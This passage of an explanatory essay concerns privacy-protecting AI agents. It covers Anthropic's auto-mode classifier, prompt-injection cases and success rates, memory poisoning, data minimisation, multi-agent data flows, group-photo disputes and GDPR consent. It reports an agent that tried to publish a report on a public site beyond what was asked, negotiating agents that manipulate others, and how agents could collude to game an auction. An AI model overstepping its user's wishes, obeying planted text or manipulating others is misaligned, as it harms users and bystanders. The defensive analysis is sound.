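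By Xu and Li's definition, this moves the product from half-autonomous towards fully autonomous, because approval by a classifier doesn't count as approval by the user. The classifier may still stop more harmful actions than the user did. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. Using both would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

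Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who choose manual approval may be doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In its March description of auto mode, Anthropic reports a harder test, which used 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions, using 10,000 actions from ordinary work.

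| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reconsideration | 0.4% | 17% |

Reconsidering made the classifier block far fewer harmless actions but let more harmful ones through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the complete check could be from about 9% to 30%. If the same rates held for a privacy agent making 560 harmless changes, the quick decision alone would block about 48 of them by mistake, and the complete check about two. The complete check would suit hiding posts, since Peter can undo a mistake. For sending information to other people, the quick decision alone is stricter and would be worth the extra interruptions.

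In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Such a classifier might take Peter's request to "tidy up my old posts" as permission to delete them. He can reduce this risk by naming the exact actions he allows.

The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the material the agent has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that neither the agent's explanations nor text planted in a file can influence its decisions. But a command to publish a post may contain only the post's number, in which case the classifier can't distinguish a post that shows a sunset from one that shows Peter's passport.

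Sometimes the destination alone reveals the problem. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Anthropic has since added sending private data outside the user's environment to the actions the classifier should never approve. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A privacy agent could treat disclosures the same way.

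Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Automated and human review can also be combined. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode was available. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, Peter would get 56 questions about his 560 posts. This risk-contingent autonomy makes sense if the 56 include most of the mistakes.

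### Losing track and losing skill

An agent can make every decision correctly and still leave Peter less able to supervise it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned in 2000 that people are less aware of changes an automated system makes, that they may stop checking automation that is highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they lose skills they no longer practise.

Yue's case fits the second warning. She said she had become overconfident because the agent had handled her test inbox well for weeks. There is much less evidence on skill loss with privacy agents. Feng and colleagues mention it as a gradual harm and suggest less autonomous agents for people who want to learn or practise. However, none of the experiments with privacy tools lasted long enough to measure skill loss.

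It would hardly matter if Peter forgot where a forum's delete button is, since he can look it up and it may have moved anyway. Losing track of what strangers can see about him is more serious, because the agent relies on his answers at each check. If he hasn't looked at his own profile for two years, he may approve the current settings without knowing what they are. The agent should show him the profile as a stranger would see it before asking him to approve the settings.

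He could also judge 20 random posts a month without seeing the agent's decisions, which takes about five minutes. One month's sample is a weak test, since 20 posts without a mistake are still consistent with an error rate of about 14%. But the monthly check keeps him familiar with what is public, and after 15 months he will have checked 300 decisions. He can combine the results only if neither the agent nor his wishes have changed.

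## Limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data

Daily caps and monthly checks limit what Peter's agent changes, but not what it can read. To find every post that reveals his address, the agent needs access to every account where he might have mentioned it. This makes the agent a single point of failure, because anyone who takes control of it gets the same access.

Suppose, for illustration, that Peter has ten accounts with separate passwords, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year. The chance that someone gets into at least one is about 9.6%, and the chance that someone gets into all ten is practically zero. If he connects them all to an agent that also has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of losing at least one rises only to about 10.5%, but the chance of losing all ten at once rises to 1%. Real accounts aren't fully independent, because someone who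 controls his email can often reset his other passwords, so connecting his email deserves more thought than connecting a photo app.

### How access and autonomy combine

| | Narrow access | Access to every account |
|---|---|---|
| Advises only | A tool that checks one draft can leak that draft | A tool that summarises everything can leak everything |
| Acts alone | A tool that clears search history can lose or leak that history | An agent can leak, change or delete anything |

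An advisory tool can therefore leak data without changing any settings. A History Sweeper that can access only Peter's search history can't reveal his medical letters.

Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so an agent that goes wrong can reach far more data than its current task involves. They add that as autonomy grows, an agent works with more data stores and its user can observe less of them. Someone who gives an agent more autonomy should therefore consider reducing its access to data.

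### Prompt injection

An agent can leak data even if nobody breaks into it. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. This works because the user's request and a stranger's comment both reach the model as text, and language models don't natively separate instructions from data, as *The Framing Gap* (2026) explains.

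According to *The Framing Gap*, the danger comes from combining confidential information, untrusted content and the power to act on the outside world. A cleanup agent can easily have all three. It has Peter's private details. It reads other people's comments and messages, so anyone who can comment on his pictures can put text in front of it. It may also be able to send messages or change who sees a post.

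In 2025, security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made the assistant leak information from those emails and files without the user clicking on anything. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a paper that calls EchoLeak the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but a cleanup agent that reads Peter's inbox would also have access to private data while reading messages from strangers.

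#### How often attacks succeed

Companies and researchers now publish success rates for these attacks. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers later models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on technical tasks that agents carried out by typing commands.

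| Model | Test conditions | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
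| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| 19 models | Command-line tasks, no defences | 3.2% to 41.9%, average 19.6% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The newer Claude models resist these attacks far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%. Attackers can also try repeatedly. A stranger could, for example, leave several comments under Peter's posts. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

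A good score may also depend on how the attackers worded their text. In *The Framing Gap*, the older model GPT-4o resisted every attack in the main test, but the most effective rewordings succeeded every time. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in the files where agents keep notes for later sessions. GPT-5.5 never gave away login details in ten trials, but when the attacker's aim was to promote a brand, it complied in all ten.

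An agent that resists attacks can still leak information it should protect. Claude Opus 5 stopped every browser attack but leaked protected information in about a third or more of the *AgentCIScope* tasks. Those leaks happened during ordinary work, so a defence against planted text wouldn't have been enough to prevent them.

### Giving the agent only what a task needs

An agent can't reveal what it never receives. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, applied this idea to agents that deal with outsiders. If a user wants a table at a restaurant, their design works as follows:

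1. The user describes the task before the agent contacts the restaurant.
2. A language model called the minimizer reads the description and the user's data, then selects what the booking needs, such as a name and a phone number.
3. A second model talks to the restaurant with only the selected data.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the user can decide whether to release it.

The restaurant's messages never reach the minimizer, so they can't influence what it selects. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this design with invented user profiles and with questions that gave a false reason for needing private information. The table compares it with a single model that had all the data.

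| Model and design | Needed data shared | Private data withheld | Private data withheld from a manipulative outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, all data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, all data | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The percentages are now only of historical interest because both models are long out of date. The design is still useful because it doesn't rely on the second model to recognize that the story is false. Its drawback was clearest with Gemini Ultra, which shared about ten percentage points less of the information the tasks needed. The user would have to supply the missing information.

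The minimizer also needs a precise task. When it received only the general area, such as "recommendations" instead of "a movie for tonight", the average share of private data withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Permitted data can also reveal other facts, such as the user's name in an email address. The minimizer still reads the whole profile, so whoever runs it remains a single point of failure.

Limiting what an agent can read works better for a restaurant booking than for a cleanup, because Peter's agent can't tell which posts reveal his address without reading them. He can instead divide the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads the posts and comments and lists the numbers of the posts to hide, but it has no web access and can't send messages. The program hides the listed posts and can do nothing else. A planted comment might still get the wrong post hidden, which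 Peter can undo, but it couldn't get his address sent to a stranger. Connecting one account at a time would limit the damage further.

Asking the agent to restrain itself is much less effective. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy and colleagues measured how often agents opened a mailbox or similar confidential source when they could have got the same fact elsewhere. Telling the agents to prefer the least intrusive source that would do reduced this only from 30% of runs to 28.9%. Labels showing how intrusive each source was reduced it to 22.7%, and the instruction and labels together reduced it to 15%.

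### Filtering what leaves

Software can also inspect whatever the agent is about to send and remove private details. The filter has to cover everything the agent sends, including its searches, its messages to other agents, and its final answer.

A strict filter can stop an agent from sending Peter's diagnosis to a hotel, but it may also remove the flight number that the hotel needs to arrange a pickup. The filter also misses details that its detector doesn't recognise, and facts that look harmless individually but reveal private information when combined.

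Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. Each piece of data has a label that stays with it when the agent copies it or combines it with other data, and rules determine where labelled data may go. If Peter's doctor's letter is labelled "health", a summary of the letter gets the same label, and the software can keep both from his employer. In their comparison, this was the only safeguard that covered both leaks from combining data and inferences built up over a session. But someone has to label the data and write the rules, and one sentence about health could block a ten-page summary that is otherwise harmless.

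### Keeping other people's text apart from commands

Filters that look for attacks in incoming text have had limited success. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on cases in which attacks succeeded especially often. Safety classifiers designed for chatbots reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%, but made some models worse at their tasks.

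Developers can also mark outside text so the model can recognise it, or train the model to treat marked text as data. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but they still depend on the model responding correctly. A firmer approach, called plan-then-execute, has the agent choose its steps before it reads any untrusted text. If the agent plans to read, sort and hide posts at Peter's request, and software holds it to that plan, a comment cannot add a step such as sending a message.

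A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. The agent couldn't rebook a flight after reading a genuine cancellation notice unless the plan already allowed for it. Planted text can still influence the agent within a permitted step, for example by making a revealing post seem harmless.

### Permissions that expire

Kochar and colleagues want users to be able to require that an agent leave when its task is done. The system would then remove the agent's access, its connections to other services and its scheduled jobs. If Peter's agent finishes on Saturday and loses its access that evening, an attacker who takes control of it on Monday can't use it to open his accounts.

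Permissions that expire quickly are inconvenient for long jobs. The daily cap spreads Peter's job over 12 days, so he has to either grant access for that long or renew it every morning. Short-lived permissions also don't prevent a leak during the job or delete copies the agent has already made.

If Peter removes the agent's permissions but keeps its memory, a planted instruction may also remain when he reconnects it. The attacks in *Bad Memory* used stored notes to influence later sessions, so he should check or clear the memory before giving the agent access again.

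### Running the detector on the user's device

If the detector runs on Peter's own phone or computer, his messages don't have to go to another company for checking. It can also remove personal details before a cloud-based agent receives them. But a model small enough to run on the device may miss more leaks or raise more false alarms, and any details it doesn't recognise still reach the agent's provider.

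Local software is also easier to check. Kochar and colleagues compare an agent that works only on the user's machine with a cloud agent that completes a purchase overnight. The user can inspect the machine to confirm that the local agent has kept no data from the session, but has to trust the company's word about the cloud agent.

### A booking that passes through several agents

All these measures apply to an agent that Peter has chosen and can configure. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. Kochar and colleagues follow a travel booking to show where the data goes:

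1. The user asks an agent to book a trip. This agent is the "orchestrator", the one that starts the chain.
2. The orchestrator reads the user's calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data.
3. It finds a travel agent, which is also software, by reading the description that agent publishes of itself. It passes on the booking through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents.
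4. The travel agent makes the booking through a separate system and sends the user's name and dates to a hotel agent.

The name and dates have now reached the travel agent, the hotel agent and the booking system, but the user typically knows about only the orchestrator. From step 3 on, the user can't see where the data goes, and the travel agent decides who else receives it.

A chain of agents can start with an approval and continue with full autonomy. Peter's agent may be half-autonomous and ask before it sends his name and dates to the travel agent. When he approves, he isn't told that a hotel agent will get them as well, and nobody asks him again when that happens. A better request would name every expected recipient, and the orchestrator would have to ask him again before anyone added another.

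Some intermediary services forward an agent's requests to whichever company runs the chosen language model, and Kochar and colleagues note that these services can also inspect what passes through them.

#### Passing preferences along the chain

On the web, a browser can attach a user's privacy preference to every request it sends. One such signal, Global Privacy Control, indicates that the user doesn't want websites to sell or share their data. MCP and A2A have no field for privacy preferences, so Kochar and colleagues put the signal in a general-purpose field and built eight prototypes. The table shows seven of them. The eighth is the weekend-trip booking, in which the agent asks before taking any action the user hasn't allowed.

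| Task | Without a preference | With preferences set |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip to Japan | The system saves the trip to the user's profile and logs it | The server blocks both and can't read the user's history |
| Answer a medical question | The conversation also goes to analytics, AI training and a drug-advertising platform | The user can turn off each use separately |
| Help with office work | An update adds an email tool and a behaviour tracker, ready for use | New tools stay off until the user approves them |
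| Research a phone on eight websites | All eight sites and the model's provider log the requests | Sites that honour the signal stop logging, but the provider's log hardly changes |
| Search the web | A profile records guesses about health, money and housing | The system still makes the guesses but doesn't keep them |
| Improve an email about a raise | The assistant keeps the draft, deleted text, pauses and its inferences | It keeps none of them |
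| Answer questions in two sessions | The assistant stores the first session and uses it in the second | It discards the first session |

In the trip-planning example, the orchestrator attaches the preference to each message, so every agent that receives the data also receives the preference. The user gets the same itinerary with or without the preference. The email, medical and search prototypes also gave the same result either way, so these protections reduce usefulness little, if at all.

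The trip-planning prototype protects data more firmly than the phone-research one, because code on the server blocks the forbidden action, whereas in phone research each website decides whether to honour the signal. An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because it depended on companies regulating themselves, and the new one could fail the same way if a hotel agent ignores it. Kochar and colleagues built these systems themselves, so their results show that passing preferences along is technically possible, but not that other companies' agents would comply.

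A preference also can't take back information that someone has already received. If the hotel needs Peter's name and dates but not his passport number, his own agent should leave the number out of its message to the travel agent instead of sending it with a request not to pass it on.

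## Content that involves other people

Peter can tell his agent to leave his passport number out of a message because the number concerns only him. But many of his old posts also concern friends and relatives, who didn't choose the agent and may not know it is sorting pictures of them.

An agent serves its user, but the data it manages may be about the user, other people or both. Research on personal privacy assistants has mostly assumed that the user and the data subject are the same person. Morel and colleagues, for example, define privacy decisions as decisions about one's own information, and expect these assistants to rarely interfere with other people's rights. That may be true for a search history, but a group photograph also contains other people's data.

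### Why the user's permission isn't enough

If Peter posts a holiday picture, his audience setting applies to everyone in it, including his friend Leon, who may have told his employer that he was ill that week. Peter's permission lets the agent use his account, but the picture could still harm Leon.

Deleting content can also harm other people. Peter may want to delete an old message thread that his friend Maya needs as proof of a loan. A shared calendar entry such as "drive Sara to the clinic" is part of Peter's schedule but also reveals something about Sara's health. If his agent deletes the entry to protect her privacy, she may lose her lift.

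Ulusoy (2022), in *Privacy in Collaborative Systems*, calls this kind of information co-owned and points out that people can expose each other without meaning to. A friend may publish someone's location or post something that lets others work it out. Removing Leon's name from the picture may therefore not be enough if the caption mentions his brother. According to Ulusoy, European data protection rules don't require a social network to get consent from everyone in a group photo, so the law doesn't fully settle the matter either.

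### What people want for their friends

Some of Xu and Li's interviewees already tried to take others into account. One said, "I have to respect my friend's privacy", and thought the friend might not want a picture made public. The same person complained that a friend had downloaded their photos without asking. Another had noticed that someone who posts no pictures can still have a long history visible under "tagged".

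In the storyboard for Xu and Li's Simulated Privacy Community, Abby likes to post pictures of family trips and outings with friends, but finds it tiring to keep asking everyone for permission. To help, the tool gives each person she knows an agent that simulates their privacy preferences. The agents learn from one another and apply the preferences automatically, and Abby can make the final edits.

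This concept came last in the ranking. Of the 39 people who ranked it against two others, 20 put it last, compared with the 13 expected by chance. Yet the median rating for how well people could relate to Abby's problem was 4 out of 5.

Part of the reason may be that the question asked about "your privacy need", which disadvantages a tool for protecting friends. The Auto Redactor, the only other concept designed partly to protect other people, also ranked low. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that people don't care about their friends' privacy.

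A good reason to dislike the concept is that nobody asks the friends. One participant liked the idea of applying everyone's preferences "without me having to ask them individually". But if the simulation of Leon approves a picture that the real Leon would have refused, he finds out only after it is public.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose Peter wants to post a photo of himself with Maya, Leon and Sara. Peter rates posting it at +6, Maya at +3, Leon at −5 and Sara at −2. Whether the photo is posted depends on the method they use to decide.

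| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader decides | Peter posts it | The other three have no say |
| Anyone may veto | Leon or Sara blocks it | A mild objection counts as much as a serious one |
| Majority vote | A 2–2 tie | The vote ignores how strongly people feel |
| Negotiation | Perhaps a different version of the photo | It takes time and may reveal people's reasons |
| Clarke-tax auction | Peter posts it and pays 4; Maya pays 1 | Leon and Sara lose and get nothing |

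The veto has one advantage that the numbers don't show: the group can reverse a mistaken refusal, but not a disclosure.

Negotiation can do better than any vote because it allows options besides "post" and "don't post". Suppose Peter crops Leon out and shows the picture only to close friends, and the four values change to +4, +2, 0 and 0. The total rises from +2 to +6, and nobody objects any more. An agent should look for a version like this before counting votes.

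*Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main kinds of software researchers have designed for deciding how to share content that involves several people. Jose Such and Michael Rovatsos had users negotiate based on preset privacy policies, and Such and Natalia Criado added a software mediator that runs the negotiation without human input. Nadin Kökciyan and colleagues built agents that try to persuade each other with arguments. Francesca Mosca, Such and Peter McBurney proposed an agent that takes into account people's values as well as the usefulness of sharing. It is also meant to explain itself and to help users whether they uploaded the content or appear in it.

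Explanations help people accept a compromise, but they can also reveal private information. If Leon's agent told Peter that Leon had told his employer he was ill, Peter would probably agree to crop the picture. The agent should instead say only that Leon doesn't want to appear in the picture, even if that is less convincing.

There is some evidence that negotiation works. Aydin and colleagues cite a 30-person study, *Bring Privacy To The Table*, in which people negotiated the settings of shared sensing devices. They often reached agreement and were more satisfied. However, a shared sensor is easier to negotiate about than a photo because the group can change its settings later.

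### How the auction works

An auction takes into account how strongly people feel. Anna Squicciarini and colleagues proposed one for social networks in 2009, and Ulusoy and Pınar Yolum used the same idea in their system PANO. Both rely on the Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke:

1. Each person, or their agent, reports a value *v* for posting the photo.
2. If the values add up to more than zero, the photo goes online. Here the total is 6 + 3 − 5 − 2 = +2.
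3. The software repeats the sum without each person in turn. Anyone whose absence would have changed the result pays a tax equal to the size of the others' total:

*tax*ᵢ = |Σ *v*ⱼ|, summed over everyone except *i*.

Without Peter, the total would be 3 − 5 − 2 = −4, so the photo would stay offline, and he pays 4. Without Maya, the total would be 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, so she pays 1. Without Leon or Sara, the photo would still go online, so they pay nothing.

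The tax discourages exaggeration. If Leon claimed −8 instead of −5, the total would be −1 and he would block the photo. But the other three values add up to +7, so he would pay a tax of 7 to avoid a loss of 5.

This protection fails if people cooperate. If Leon and Sara both claim −10, they block the photo, and neither pays, because the other's objection would have been enough to block it. Two agents that exchange messages could easily arrange this.

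The tax also doesn't compensate Leon. If it went to him, he could get more money by exaggerating his objection just short of blocking the photo. If the payments are real money and leave the group, Peter and Maya each end up 2 better off, Leon 5 worse off and Sara 2 worse off. Together the four lose 3, so they would have done better to leave the photo offline.

#### How people behave in such an auction

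Aydin and colleagues turned PANO into a game called RESOLVE and tested it with 40 people. Participants photographed themselves imitating 16 emojis and rated how likely they were to share each portrait. The software then placed each portrait in a grid with three other people, like a screenshot of a video meeting.

For each group picture, participants chose "share" or "not share" and bid between 1 and 20 credits. They then saw what the other three players had chosen and could change their own choice and bid. The other players were programs with scripted decisions.

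RESOLVE charges winners their whole bid, plus a fixed 5 credits if they changed the result, instead of the textbook tax. In the example, Peter would pay 11 credits and Maya 8. This gives people a reason to bid less than a picture is worth to them, and in 122 cases participants who were winning kept their choice but lowered their bid.

Participants won the first round in 453 of 640 cases and then changed their choice in only seven of those. They kept their choice in 101 cases in which most of the group disagreed with them. When they were losing, they changed their choice in 45 of 187 cases.

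Participants reversed 36 of their 280 initial choices to share (13%), compared with 16 of their 360 initial choices not to share (4%). When a losing participant dropped an objection, they were nearly always the only person who had objected.

The game may make people look more selfish than they are. Participants earned lottery tickets for pictures on which they won both rounds, so giving way could mean earning fewer tickets. The other people in the pictures were also strangers, and Peter would probably treat Leon with more consideration.

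In 371 cases, participants had said they were unlikely or very unlikely to share the portrait. In 109 of those (29%), they chose "share" in both rounds once it was part of a group picture. The credits may have influenced their choices, but when Leon's agent predicts his wishes, it shouldn't assume that his rules for selfies also apply to group photos.

### Should people trade privacy?

The best argument for an auction is that the other methods ignore how much people care. With a veto, Sara could block a picture that matters a great deal to Peter because she dislikes her haircut. Credits also avoid the worst problem with money, since a rich friend can't buy more of them. In RESOLVE, everyone starts with 50 credits and gets ten more for each picture. Aydin and colleagues intended this limit to make the game fairer, because someone who always bids high soon has few credits left.

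But some people have good reason to object every time. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example, may need to stay out of every picture. In RESOLVE, a player who bids the maximum of 20 credits and wins each time can stay out of five pictures, or only three if they also pay the tax each time, so the person with the most to lose may run out of credits first.

The auction also depends on accurate numbers, which an agent may have to guess. If Leon's agent reports −5 when his true value is −8, the photo goes online even though the correct total is −1. Children and people without an agent may not be able to bid at all.

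Auctions suit minor disputes, such as which of five similar pictures to post. If a photo reveals someone's health, home or whereabouts, or shows a child, anyone affected should have a free veto. Anyone who says that being found would put them in danger should have the same veto, without having to give a reason.

### Tests of agents that handle several people's secrets

An agent first has to recognise whom the content affects. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented situations involving data such as group photos, calendars and chats. Six models scored above 90% at recognising that the data concerned several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected.

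The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answer was always "yes". The correct answer to whether sharing was appropriate never varied either. It was always "no", yet five models scored below 77%. The models were all from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now old, but a tool that runs on the user's own device might use a model of similar size.

The agent must keep track of who may know what. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 562 simulated work chats. An assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that employee's private circumstances, such as an illness. A colleague then asked a question that the assistant could answer without revealing those circumstances. In one comparison, the assistant also received a note about what to withhold from whom.

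| Model | Leaked in a private chat | Leaked in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group than in private conversations, so a model that does well in private may be a poor choice for a family chat.

MuPPET's assistant protects one person's secrets. In *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026), agents also had to coordinate with other people's agents. For example, David's and Emma's agents have to plan a joint workout without revealing that David has an irregular heartbeat or that Emma is training for a triathlon. They might suggest an early swim at an easy pace.

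Without privacy instructions, the eight models leaked 14% to 29% of the private items when different users' agents coordinated, and 16% to 30% in group chats. They completed 68% to 94% of the tasks across all scenarios. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which compares such benchmarks, notes that MuPPET scores a single action while AgentSocialBench covers several steps, so their leak rates aren't directly comparable.

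Instructions reduced outright disclosure, but agents also learned phrases such as "has some health considerations" and used them when they could have said nothing. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox. They counted hints as leaks, so it increased the overall leak rate between different users' agents. "Leon would rather not appear in this picture" is therefore safer than "Leon has work-related reasons".

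#### Agents that have to agree

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to a real dispute. In each of its 200 simulated negotiations, three to seven agents with conflicting interests had up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. Each agent had private information that affected what it could accept. One task was to plan a renewable energy project within limits on cost and consumer price increases.

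| Model | Private information leaked, no instruction | Leaked when told what to keep private | Agreement, no instruction | Agreement when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's leak rate as up to 35.1% even with explicit instructions, but the detailed results give 25.0% for that condition. Most of the leaks were hints rather than full disclosures.

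The agents revealed a lot of private information and still rarely agreed. In an earlier version of the benchmark, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), agents reached agreement in only 10.8% of the tasks in which they leaked at most 10% of the private information. Juneja and colleagues see a trade-off between privacy and success, which is likely in their tasks because the private information was essential to solving them. Four friends arguing about a photo have a simpler problem, because Leon's agent can agree to crop him out without explaining why.

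Without privacy instructions, agents using GPT-5 tried to manipulate others in 18% of cases, and agents using GPT-4 did so in 87.8%. If agents negotiate to settle a dispute between friends, the friend with the pushier agent may get their way.

One agent could serve the whole group instead, but this has problems too. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed instructions from several users with an accuracy of 0.86 when the users agreed and 0.62 when their requests conflicted. Privacy protection also weakened during longer conversations, with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku's privacy score falling from 0.97 in the first round to 0.82 by the fifth.

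Newer models may do better at all of this, though GPT-6 Astra still leaked information in more than a third of the *AgentCIScope* tasks. None of these tests had agents settle a dispute over a photo, so they don't show how often Peter's and Leon's agents would agree.

### What each degree of autonomy changes

A user-controlled tool can point out that Leon is in the picture and suggest that Peter ask him. Peter may know things about the friendship that no agent has access to. But if he asks about 40 pictures separately, his friends end up doing part of his cleanup. It would be better for the tool to group them, so that Peter can send Leon all the pictures from one trip and ask which he wants to keep private. The tool can detect that there is a second person and let Peter say who it is, so it doesn't need to recognise Leon's face.

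If Peter wants to post a picture that includes Leon, a half-autonomous agent can blur Leon's face and hold the picture until someone approves it. Peter can approve the post for himself, but only Leon can say whether he minds being in it, so asking Peter alone protects Peter but does little for Leon. The agent should also ask Leon, and keep his face blurred if he doesn't answer. It should show him the caption and the intended audience too, since people may recognise him even with his face blurred.

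Fully autonomous agents could settle the matter among themselves without any of the four friends knowing. This would save everyone time, but Leon can't correct his agent's mistake if he never hears about the decision. If Sara has no agent, the other three agents could agree unanimously without her.

As with Peter's own posts, agents should act without approval only to restrict who can see something, and only if the change is easy to undo. For example, they could agree to hide an old group photo from strangers, then tell everyone in it. Making the photo visible to more people would require approval from each person in it.

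Agents shouldn't treat deletion as a harmless way to protect people, because others involved may want to keep the content. For example, Peter's agent can remove his tag from a picture or hide his copy without taking the picture out of Maya's album. It can also delete his copy of a message thread with Maya without deleting hers. If the platform only allows deletion for everyone, the agent should ask Maya first.

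## Consent, legal responsibility and whose interests the agent serves

Maya and Leon have a say over a group photo because it also concerns them. European law also reserves some decisions about Peter's own data for him, however well his agent can predict them. The agent's refusal of advertising cookies on his behalf can be valid, but its acceptance is probably invalid, even if he would have accepted them himself.

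### Four kinds of decision

Morel and Fischer-Hübner sort privacy decisions into four types: permissions, preferences (mere wishes), consent and rejection. Consent is one of the legal grounds on which a company can process personal data. Rejection covers refusing or withdrawing consent, objecting to processing and opting out of marketing. The table compares these types at three levels of automation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

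| Decision | Manual | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user chooses a setting | Software recommends a setting and the user accepts it | Withdrawing access in an emergency is possible; granting it without the user is problematic |
| Preference | The user writes a rule | Software offers to update the rule after the user makes an exception | Compatible with the consent rules, but loosening a preference is questionable |
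| Consent | The user fills in a form | Software asks at the moment the data is needed | Lawfulness "highly questionable" |
| Rejection | The user switches on an opt-out | Software simplifies the choices | Can be lawful |

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear statement or action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Consent to the use of sensitive data, such as health records, requires an express statement. The rules for objecting to direct marketing and some other processing are more relaxed. Article 21(5) lets people object "by automated means using technical specifications".

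The browser extension "I don't care about cookies" accepts cookie policies automatically, so by this reasoning it gives no valid consent. Consent-O-Matic, another extension, only refuses cookies, and leaves any banner it can't handle on the screen. A Firefox feature refused cookies where it could and otherwise accepted them, which made it lawful on some websites and legally doubtful on others.

In one proposed design, an assistant agrees to share data but delays the disclosure so that the user can object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reject this as a form of consent because failing to object isn't a clear act of agreement. A waiting period can make an agent's deletions safer, but the user's silence still isn't consent.

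### How far the restriction reaches

Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automated decisions "are almost always in conflict with legal requirements", except for rejection. Their own analysis supports the narrower conclusion that automated consent has a serious legal problem, while for permissions and preferences much depends on whether the agent makes them stricter or looser.

The objection to looser preferences relies on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires strong protection by default. That duty falls on the company processing the data. It clearly limits a platform that loosens Peter's settings without asking him, but it may not stop Peter from choosing his own software to loosen them.

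Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing data. If Peter's agent books a hotel room, the hotel can use his name because it needs the name to fulfil the contract. The rules on valid consent may invalidate a harmless click on a cookie banner, but they don't stop the agent from emailing his doctor's letter to his employer by mistake. Other rules and the limits Peter has set have to cover that far more damaging disclosure.

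### Can a general instruction count as consent?

Peter might argue that his agent only carries out a decision he has already made. The GDPR gives this argument some support. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory introduction, mentions "choosing technical settings" as one way to consent, and instructing an agent is also a deliberate act. Whether the instruction is enough depends on what he knew when he gave it:

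- "Accept whatever you think I would accept" names no company, data or purpose. The agent makes the decision by predicting his answer, and even a correct prediction that he would agree isn't agreement.
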